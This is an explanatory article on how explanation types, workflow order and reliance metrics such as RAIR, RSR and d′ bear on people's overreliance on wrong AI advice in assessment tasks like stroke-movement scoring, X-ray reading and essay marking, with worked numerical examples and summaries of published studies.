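# How explanation types affect overreliance on wrong AI advice in assessment tasks

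## Judging a case with AI advice and an explanation

In AI-assisted assessment, a person judges a case while an AI system proposes an answer, often with an explanation, and the person makes the final decision. Researchers have tried this arrangement with radiologists, rehabilitation therapists and teachers, among others. Its safety depends on the person noticing when the AI is wrong. People often fail to notice and accept the wrong answer, which researchers call overreliance. Designers add explanations partly because they hope that seeing how the AI reached an answer will help people spot wrong ones. Experiments have had mixed results, and in some of them explanations led people to accept more wrong answers.

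### Assessment tasks

In an assessment task, a person gives a case a score, grade or category that someone can check against a reference judgement. Writing an exercise plan for a patient is not an assessment task, because there is no agreed score to check the plan against.

Scoring how well a stroke patient moves is an assessment task of this kind. In *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment*, Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020) interviewed nine therapists about this task and developed scoring guidelines with three of them. For range of motion, a patient gets 0 for hardly moving, 1 for getting less than half-way to the target position and 2 for reaching it. A separate score covers compensation, which means using other joints to make up for a weak one, such as lifting the shoulder to bring a cup to the mouth. The guidelines leave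 room for judgement because they give no score for a movement that passes the half-way point but stops short of the target. One therapist said that "there is no exact single normality for assessment". Therapists first look at the side of the body that the stroke did not affect, then use it as the patient's own norm for judging the affected side.

A radiologist reading an X-ray does many small assessment tasks at once. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and a list of 33 possible findings. For each finding on each image, the radiologists estimated its likelihood, marked it present or absent, and could ask for a colleague's opinion. A teacher giving an essay a mark or a degree class is also doing an assessment task, usually with looser criteria.

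### The reference judgement

The reference judgement is the score that researchers treat as correct for a case. AI advice counts as right if it matches this score and wrong if it does not. Weaknesses in the reference judgement therefore affect any measure of how often people accept wrong advice.

In the rehabilitation research, a single therapist, the one who had worked most with the patients, set the reference scores by watching the recordings without seeing the system's analysis. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, also treated one therapist's annotations as correct when they tested explanations on therapists and laypeople. A participant who disagreed with that therapist for sound clinical reasons would still count as mistaken.

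Panels reduce dependence on one person but do not remove disagreement. Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present when at least half of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it. To make the task hard, they favoured images on which the panel agreed least. The panel's Fleiss' kappa was 0.44, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

A comparison between an AI and people can favour the AI when the reference comes from the same source as its training data. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight sleep specialists to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain-wave recordings. They scored the results against two references. One was the clinical standard also used to train the AI. The other was a consensus of several annotators, built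 by a statistical procedure that also estimated each annotator's reliability. Against the clinical standard, the AI alone and the specialists with AI help both did better than unaided specialists. The AI had an advantage here because it had learned that standard and the specialists had not.

Essay marking perhaps has the weakest reference standards. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that human markers agreed very little, and that an AI given the marking scheme and five example scripts came close to their average mark (64.0 against 66.3). It also notes that a system can come this close to the average by learning which marks are common, without telling good essays from bad ones.

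Some researchers avoid part of the problem by making the advice wrong on purpose. In an experiment that the psychology news site PsyPost describes, over 1,300 teachers in Greece graded student work that came with a wrong score. The researchers randomly labeled the score as coming from an AI system or a human colleague. A planted error leaves no dispute about whether the AI or the reference was wrong, but it may not resemble the errors a real system makes.

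### Advice, and the explanation that comes with it

AI advice is the score or category that the AI proposes for a case. In the X-ray study, the advice was a confidence figure for each finding, with a red triangle wherever that figure reached 60%. The AI's answers matched the reference for 94% of findings, but a system that never flagged anything would have scored about 93%, because only about 7% of the findings were present. When the AI flagged a finding, it was right 52% of the time. Current general-purpose systems are also often wrong on some tasks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that three leading models, including the April 2026 versions of Claude and ChatGPT, matched the human degree class for only about half of more than 750 psychology essays.

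An explanation is information about why the AI gave its advice. An experimenter can show either without the other. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial listed in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry, teachers grade short pieces of student work, each shown with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade plus some context and a one-sentence rationale. Because the last version adds context as well as a rationale, comparing it with the grade alone would not isolate the effect of the explanation. Advice and explanation can also conflict in ordinary use. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found that teachers had to sort out discrepancies between an AI's comments and its grades, and that they valued the comments even when they doubted the scores.

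Three types of explanation recur in experiments on assessment:

- A salient-feature explanation displays the inputs that contributed most to the AI's answer, such as the three joint measurements that weighed most in a movement score.
- A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs, chosen by the system, that would change the AI's answer.
- A what-if explanation is a tool with which the assessor changes the inputs and sees the AI's new answer, for example by moving sliders like those in the diagnosis system of *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022).

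Studies use the term "what-if explanation" differently. Lee and Chew use it for their counterfactuals, although in their study the system picked the changes and the assessor only read them.

All three types of explanation describe how the model got from its inputs to its answer, so a wrong answer can come with a sensible explanation. If an input is false, or if the model learned a rule that does not fit this patient, the explanation can be accurate while the answer is wrong. Both problems occur in movement scoring. Lee and colleagues' system took joint positions from a camera-based sensor whose readings were noisy enough to need smoothing. They also warned that a model could misjudge a new patient who compensates in a way that no patient in the training data did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that the advice can also be right while the explanation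 is wrong.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites cognitive science research which found that people take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and do not weigh its content case by case. It also cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

### An invented example

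A small invented case makes the difference between a faulty answer and a faulty explanation easier to see. A patient recovering from a stroke lifts a cup to the mouth in front of a camera. A model turns the recording into three readings, each from 0 to 1, and computes

score = 0.5 × elbow bend + 0.2 × shoulder lift + 0.3 × trunk steadiness.

The model outputs "full range" if the score is 0.6 or more and "limited range" if it is lower. The camera has misread the elbow.

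| | Weight | Camera reading | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow bend | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shoulder lift | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trunk steadiness | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score | | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Answer | | full range | limited range |

The model computes 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.66 from the camera's readings and advises "full range". With the true elbow value, the first term would be 0.35 and the total 0.56, which the formula classes as "limited range". Suppose the reference judgement is also "limited range". Then the advice is wrong only because the camera misread the elbow.

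The model's arithmetic is correct. An explanation that names elbow bend as the main reason for the score would describe the model correctly, and it would sound right to a therapist because the exercise is mostly bending the elbow. To catch the error, the therapist has to compare the elbow reading with the arm in the video.

### Advice at once, or own judgement first

In both experiments and real workplaces, assessors either see the AI's advice from the start, or first commit to a provisional answer, then see the advice and may revise. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these workflows "AI-first" and "human-first". Other papers call them concurrent and sequential designs, or one-step and two-step designs.

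If the therapist in the invented example answers "full range" after seeing the advice from the start, a researcher knows only that she accepted wrong advice. She may have seen a limited movement and changed her mind because of the advice, or she may have misjudged the video herself and reached the same wrong answer as the AI. Recording her answer before she sees the advice distinguishes the two cases. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer when each is either right or wrong. Without the first answer, only four combinations remain, and none shows whether the person changed their mind. This is largely why 20 of the 22 studies in their review asked for the person's own judgement first. Four studies used the concurrent order, and some of these used both orders.

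The usual procedure is called the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a version in which participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it, and decided again. Lee and Chew followed the same order, with participants scoring movement from the video alone and then giving a final score after seeing the AI's output and explanation.

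Cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice provide most of the information, because switching to the AI's answer is a direct sign of reliance. In an exploratory analysis of 206 such cases from 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who had been more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58).

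Researchers can still measure the influence of advice shown at once if they have another group to compare with. Fogliato and colleagues assigned 11 of their radiologists to see the AI's output immediately and 8 to see it after a provisional reading. They compared findings just below and just above the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence barely differs but the red triangle appears. Radiologists who saw the advice at once marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the other group. The second group had answered before any triangle appeared and seldom changed its answers, so most of its smaller increase probably reflects what was visible in the images. The extra increase in the first group suggests anchoring, in which a value seen early influences later judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports anchoring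 in trained pathologists too.

Asking people for a first answer is useful for measurement, but it also changes what they do. The radiologists who had committed to a reading revised only 70 of 10,560 findings. Those 70 were about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. On findings where experts normally agree, which have the most reliable reference, their accuracy was 66% when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for colleagues who saw the advice immediately. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. The gain on wrong advice could be chance, since there were so few participants and the standard errors were 4 points for the 66% and 2 points for the 62%. Still, the pattern fits the warning in *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) that delaying the advice may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, the rejection of right advice.

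A result from one order may therefore not hold for the other. An explanation can do less to mislead or help people who rarely change their first answer. The order used in practice also does not always match the one tested in the laboratory. In the sleep study, using the AI as a later check improved the counts of arousals more than having it from the start, but most of the specialists preferred the second option, which was also faster. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 148 radiologists who received AI alerts for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts came after they had opened the case, so the AI served as a check alongside their own reading. When the AI flagged an embolism, the radiologists diagnosed one 84.1% of the time. That figure does not measure how many of those diagnoses they would have made without the alert.

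## What overreliance is and how it is measured

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Some researchers define overreliance more strictly, counting only cases in which the person first had the correct answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. For the same behaviour, the reported rate can differ several-fold depending on the definition.

### Trust, agreement and automation bias

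Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) treat reliance as an observable action. Following research on automation, they define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes accepting vulnerability to another party (trust) from acting on that party's advice (reliance).

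Schemmer and colleagues use the example of a bank adviser to show how trust and reliance can differ. A client who distrusts the adviser may still decide that following the advice is the best option available, while a client who generally trusts the adviser may reject a particular recommendation.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for recording what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a trust scale with how often they followed the AI's advice. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people followed the advice only when it was correct.

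Agreement with the AI is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It counts both right and wrong advice that the person accepted, so it may be high only because the AI was usually right. Agreement between assessors is a separate measure that compares people's answers with one another.

Automation bias is a tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. It is one possible cause of overreliance, and Raees and Papangelis also mention complacency and a belief that the system is superior. A count of accepted wrong answers does not show that automation bias occurred, because it includes cases in which the person independently made the same mistake as the AI.

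### The four outcomes

When a person accepts or rejects advice that is either right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Advice is wrong | Advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | overreliance | correct acceptance |
| Person rejects it | correct rejection | underreliance |

The overreliance rate is the number of wrong answers accepted divided by all the wrong answers shown, and the underreliance rate is the number of right answers rejected divided by all the right answers shown. A person who accepts everything has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of zero, and a person who rejects everything has the reverse. Neither has judged the advice, but a study that reported only one rate would give one of them a perfect score.

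In a two-way decision, such as full or limited range, rejecting wrong advice always produces the correct answer, but with three or more possible scores it may not. If a movement deserves a 2 and the AI proposes a 1, a therapist can reject the advice and still choose 0, which is also wrong. For such tasks, a study also has to report how many final answers were correct when the advice was wrong.

### What a first judgement adds

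The four outcomes do not show what the person would have answered alone, so stricter measures also use the answer given before seeing the advice. In a two-way decision, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can form eight sequences, and Schemmer and colleagues count only the four in which the first answer and the advice differ.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome from acceptance alone | Outcome using the first answer |
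|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct acceptance | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | correct rejection | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| right | right | right | correct acceptance | excluded |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | excluded |
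| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | excluded |
| wrong | wrong | right | correct rejection | excluded |

Two measures follow from the first four rows:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

RAIR is the share of cases with a wrong initial answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the advice. RSR is the share of cases with a correct initial answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer. Someone who always made the better choice would score 1 on both. Overreliance in the strict sense is 1 − RSR.

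Schemmer and colleagues exclude the other four rows because reliance cannot be observed in them. Suppose a therapist answers "full range", sees that the AI also says "full range" and confirms her answer. She would have given the same final answer whether she ignored the AI or deferred to it. If she instead changes to "limited range", she contradicts both the AI and her own first answer, and it is unclear what she relied on.

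A hypothetical example illustrates how much the exclusion matters. A therapist classifies 40 recordings as full or limited range, with advice from an AI that is right on 30 of them.

| | AI right (30 cases) | AI wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matches the advice | 20, keeps all | 5, keeps all |
| First answer differs from the advice | 10, switches in 6 | 5, switches in 1 |

She ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 6 of 10 cases, so her overreliance rate is 60% if acceptance alone counts. She had already made the same mistake in 5 of those 6 cases, so she would have "accepted" 50% of the AI's wrong answers even if she had ignored it. She switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 1 of 5 opportunities, which gives an RSR of 0.8 and a strict overreliance rate of 20%. Her RAIR is 0.6.

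The overreliance formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review gives a third figure. It divides the number of correct first answers that people gave up by the number of initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. For this therapist, that is 1 in 15, or 7%. This rate falls whenever the AI corrects more of a person's mistakes, even if the person resists wrong advice no better than before.

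Because RAIR and RSR exclude cases where the person and the AI give the same answer, they cannot count cases where a good explanation exposes a mistake that both made. People may also check these cases least, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research showing that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinize its reasoning less. The four outcomes behind RAIR and RSR also don't cover cases where the person and the AI disagree and are both wrong, which can happen in tasks with more than two categories. For example, a therapist may answer 0 and the AI 1 when the correct score is 2.

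The first judgement is also less independent than it looks, because by the twentieth case a participant has already seen the AI's advice on nineteen others. This issue came up in an online experiment reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), in which 46 participants classified fictitious patients as having a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two versions of the AI, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases, a problem known as class imbalance. An AI trained on such imbalanced data tends to overpredict dengue, so its mistakes are concentrated in that diagnosis.

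Von Felten and colleagues report that class imbalance made it harder for people to match their reliance to the quality of the advice, while the balanced version helped them improve over time. The imbalance and base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common each disease is, also reinforced each other. The researchers noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing any advice, so they added the trial number to their analysis. Without that step, a person who had gradually picked up the AI's bias toward dengue would seem to agree with it independently, and those cases would drop out of RAIR and RSR because the person's first answer already matched the advice.

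Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis sorted 22 studies into three approaches. Ten studies measured only whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, and ten used measures like those of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two classified the AI's influence on people as beneficial or harmful, an approach that labels all eight sequences. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, although accuracy alone does not separate right from wrong advice. Thirteen studies reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so some of them cannot show whether underreliance rose as overreliance fell. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay users or crowd workers, so they provide limited evidence about specialists.

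For numerical scores such as essay marks, some researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A marker who starts at 60, sees a suggestion of 70 and ends at 64 has a weight of advice of 0.4. The review's appendix prints this fraction upside down. Its formula for RSR also seems to be misprinted, because the numerator and denominator are identical and the result is always 1.

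### Discrimination and general distrust

A person can accept fewer wrong answers by getting better at recognising them, or by rejecting more advice of every kind. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with signal detection theory, a psychological framework for studying how people pick out a signal from noise.

We can model each piece of advice as raising some amount of suspicion, with the assessor rejecting any advice that raises suspicion above a threshold. Wrong advice raises more suspicion on average, but some right advice looks odd and some wrong advice looks convincing. Rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, and rejecting right advice counts as a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same convention for language models that check recommendations.

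The theory describes the assessor with two numbers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first number, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures discrimination. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d′ is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations, and that a person with a d′ of zero cannot tell signal from noise. The second number, c, is the criterion, which describes where the assessor sets the threshold for rejecting advice. The higher c is, the more suspicious advice must look before the assessor rejects it.

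Suppose researchers test two displays on a decision with two options. With display A, people reject 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. With display B, they reject 60% of wrong advice and 22% of right advice.

For A, d′ = −0.253 − (−1.282) = 1.029. For B, d′ = 0.253 − (−0.772) = 1.025. Both are about 1.03, so people discriminate equally well with either display, but the criterion drops from 0.77 with A to 0.26 with B.

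| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (hits) | 40% | 60% |
| Right advice rejected (false alarms) | 10% | 22% |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 37.5% of the time | 59% | 67% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time | 85% | 76% |

A study of wrong advice alone could correctly show that display B cut overreliance from 60% to 40%. But B only increased general distrust, making people more likely to reject advice, right or wrong, without improving their discrimination. Subtracting false alarms from hits can hide this too. The difference grows from 30 points with A to 38 points with B, which looks like better discrimination, but moving the threshold towards the middle of the two distributions widens the difference without changing d′. This conclusion assumes, as is usual, that suspicion follows two normal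 curves of equal width.

Whether general distrust helps depends on how often the AI is right. The distrustful users of display B make more correct decisions than users of the other display if the AI is right only 37.5% of the time, because most of its advice is wrong, but fewer if it is right 90% of the time. In the 90% case, users of both displays also do worse than if they accepted all advice, which would make 90% of their decisions correct. With a d′ of 1.03, the best possible threshold for rejecting advice would be so high that users would reject only about 5% of wrong advice and 0.4% of right advice, for an accuracy of about 90.2%.

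Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this kind of analysis to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They define a hit as accepting right advice, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people's first answer was correct and the AI wrongly disagreed, people kept their answer in 80% of cases. But they also tended to resist right advice, adopting the AI's answer in only 34% of cases when it disagreed and was right.

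Participants rejected 80% of wrong advice and 66% of right advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.43. They mostly stuck with their first answer. By the same figures, they were right in about 52% of disagreements with the AI, whereas always switching to its answer would have made them right in about 62%. The problem was most obvious in a dataset of hotel reviews, where people had to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, yet they took too little of its advice.

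Four of these datasets also included a total of 16 conditions in which the advice came with an explanation. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or readiness to accept advice.

Explanations can also make people more accepting of advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations improved an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 points in another. The paper cautions against concluding from such gains that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These results would make sense if explanations made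 people follow all advice a little more often and most of the advice was right.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar shift. Explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, by between 0.3 and 32.9%, meaning that people took more right advice when they had been wrong. They also produced a lower RSR than no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6%, meaning that people gave up more correct answers when the AI was wrong. Judged on only one of these measures, the examples would have looked like either a success or a failure.

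An estimate of d′ needs a reasonable number of cases per person. If someone rejects every wrong answer, the hit rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and correcting false alarms the same way. With this correction, a therapist who sees five wrong and five right answers, and rejects all the wrong ones and one right one, has rates of 5.5/6 and 1.5/6 and a d′ of about 2.06. If she had missed one wrong answer, her d′ would have been about 1.35, so with this few cases a single decision can look like a large difference in skill.

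An explanation can improve discrimination (d′) only if wrong advice differs from right advice in some way that the assessor can notice. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which do not. If all of an AI's errors were random, people could do no better than always follow whichever was more accurate on average, the AI or themselves.

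### The net effect on accuracy

For a two-way decision, a short formula combines the benefits and costs of changing a display:

net effect = (share of wrong advice × gain in rejecting it) − (share of right advice × loss in accepting it)

People shown display B instead of display A reject wrong advice 20 percentage points more often and accept right advice 12 points less often. If the AI is right 37.5% of the time, switching from A to B changes the accuracy of their decisions by 0.625 × 20 − 0.375 × 12 = +8 points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the change is 0.10 × 20 − 0.90 × 12 = −8.8 points. Decisions are equally accurate with either display when the AI is right 62.5% of the time.

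The formula also shows that the more accurate the AI is, the more a display has to do to produce a net gain. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the display has to raise the rejection rate for wrong answers by more than nine percentage points for every point it adds to the rejection rate for right answers. At the 77% accuracy in Berger and colleagues' datasets, the ratio is a little over three to one.

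Researchers need many examples of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, so they may include far more than a working system would produce. A display that encourages distrust can then raise accuracy in the laboratory but lower it in a clinic. Putting the clinic's share of wrong advice into the formula corrects for only part of this, because assessors who rarely meet an error may become less suspicious than those in the experiment. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Where missing an impairment is much worse than a false alarm, some general distrust may be worth the loss in accuracy.

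A similar calculation works for any task if researchers report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave lay participants questions on reading comprehension, factual knowledge, science and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Some participants answered without help, while others saw the two answers that the language model GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a brief explanation. The comparison used 122 questions from the set on which the model was least confident. The model's own answer was right on 46 of them (38%).

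| | Without help | With the top two answers | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI incorrect (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

Weighting each gain by its share of the questions gives 6.6 points from the questions the AI got right and 3.3 points from those it got wrong. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the questions the AI got right, which were fewer than two fifths of the total. The gain on the questions it got wrong may be due to chance.

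Xu and colleagues interpret the difference between the two gains as a sign of overreliance. They add that 61% of participants adopted one of the AI's suggestions even when it was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. The evidence for overreliance in the strict sense is weaker. Participants did not answer before seeing the suggestions, so there is no way to count how often someone gave up a correct answer. Accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong, and some participants who adopted a suggestion on those questions were still right, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. The confidence intervals of the two gains also overlap, and the researchers did not test whether the gains differ.

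A question-by-question analysis of the full low-confidence set of 191 questions gives more direct evidence of harm. On 15 questions with two wrong suggestions, most participants who saw the suggestions answered wrongly, while most unaided participants answered correctly. Many of these questions were tedious to work through, and Xu and colleagues suggest that people took the AI's answer as a shortcut. On 18 other questions with two wrong suggestions, most participants still found the correct answer, often because one suggestion was nearly right and easy to check and correct.

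## Explanations that highlight the most important features

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that most experiments on explanations in AI-assisted decisions have used salient features, the inputs that contributed most to the AI's answer. To catch wrong advice using this kind of explanation, an assessor has to notice that the AI's reasons conflict with what they know about the task.

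### Tables, text and images

For a table of data, the display is usually a bar chart. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, participants used details such as age, occupation and weekly working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each detail had a bar that pointed right if the detail raised the model's estimate and left if the detail lowered it. Longer bars meant larger effects. For text, the software colours words. In a second task, participants guessed a person's profession from an online biography, in which red words supported the AI's answer and blue words supported other professions. For an image, the display is a heat map, or saliency map, laid over the picture.

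Chen and colleagues produced both of their displays with LIME, a widely used method that approximates a complex model with a simple weighted sum. The approximation only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one being explained. The displays show the weights as bars or colours.

Heat maps for medical images often come from a method called Grad-CAM. An image-recognition network turns a picture into a coarse grid of detected patterns before it gives an answer. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on each pattern, then colours the parts of the grid where the influential patterns are strongest. The chest X-ray network tested in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) had a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. A map this coarse can highlight a region of the lung, but it can't show what the network detected there.

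### How SHAP calculates contributions

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is another common method, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the members, and the difference between the model's score for a case and its average score as the winnings.

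For a model with n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S have their actual values for this case and the others vary as they do across typical cases. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in that average when i is also set to its actual value. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

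For example, suppose each of the three readings in the invented movement score averages 0.5 across patients. Because the model is a weighted sum, an unknown input can take its average value.

1. With all three inputs at their averages, the score is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.50.
2. Changing elbow bend to the camera's reading of 0.9 raises the score to 0.70, a change of +0.20.
3. Changing shoulder lift to 0.6 raises it to 0.72, a change of +0.02.
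4. Changing trunk steadiness to 0.3 lowers it to 0.66, a change of −0.06.
5. SHAP repeats these steps for the other five possible orders and averages the changes for each input.

In this model, the elbow adds 0.20 whether it comes first, second or last, so the formula gives (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) × 0.20 = 0.20. For any weighted sum, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its reading and the average.

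| | Weight | Camera reading | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow bend | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Shoulder lift | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.02 |
| Trunk steadiness | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Total | | | | +0.16 |

The total of 0.16 is the difference between this patient's score of 0.66 and the average score of 0.50. SHAP contributions always add up to this difference.

Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. If the model added a bonus of 0.06 whenever the elbow and shoulder readings were both above 0.5, and unknown inputs still took their average values, the bonus would appear only once both readings were known. Whichever reading came second would get the whole bonus. Each comes second in half of the orders, so SHAP would credit each with 0.03. The number of sets doubles with every extra input and passes a million at 20, so software usually estimates the contributions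 from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

Contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the group's average elbow reading were 0.9, perhaps because the group consisted of healthy people, the elbow's contribution would be zero. The elbow would then disappear from a list of main reasons, even though the model and the patient's score had not changed.

### What the display leaves out

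In the invented example, a salient-feature display would correctly show elbow bend as the main reason for the answer "full range", because with an average elbow reading the score would have been 0.46, below the threshold of 0.6.

However, the display would not show that the camera had misread the elbow. The elbow would still have made the largest contribution (+0.10) with the true value of 0.7, so a therapist who sees only the ranking could not detect the error. The misread value would double the length of the bar, but she would not know how long the bar should be. She would need to see the reading itself to check it against the video.

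### When the reasons look wrong

Highlighting the most important features can expose an error when one of them clearly should not matter. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. Such visits tend to precede death, but the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* (2022) describes systems for detecting COVID-19 that relied on markers, annotations and borders in X-rays instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

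*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (2026) argues that heat maps can catch such faults before a model reaches patients. In the models it discusses, which predict from photographs how hard it will be to insert a breathing tube, a heat map that highlighted background texture would reveal a problem that accuracy figures could miss. But that is a job for auditors, who can study many maps with no patient waiting. Clinicians who use the model see one case at a time and have a diagnosis to make.

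In a 2023 randomised trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when an AI gives bad reasons for its advice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without AI advice and six with it, and about half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the advice.

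The advice came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. One such bias was to rate pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The biased model's heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs.

| Source of advice | Advice only | Advice with heat map |
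|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The table shows the change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The trial gives no good evidence that the maps helped, although it cannot rule out that they recovered more than half of the loss. It also gives no sign that they increased overreliance, since accuracy was slightly higher with them for both models. Comparing the two models only approximates comparing right and wrong advice, because the standard model also makes mistakes.

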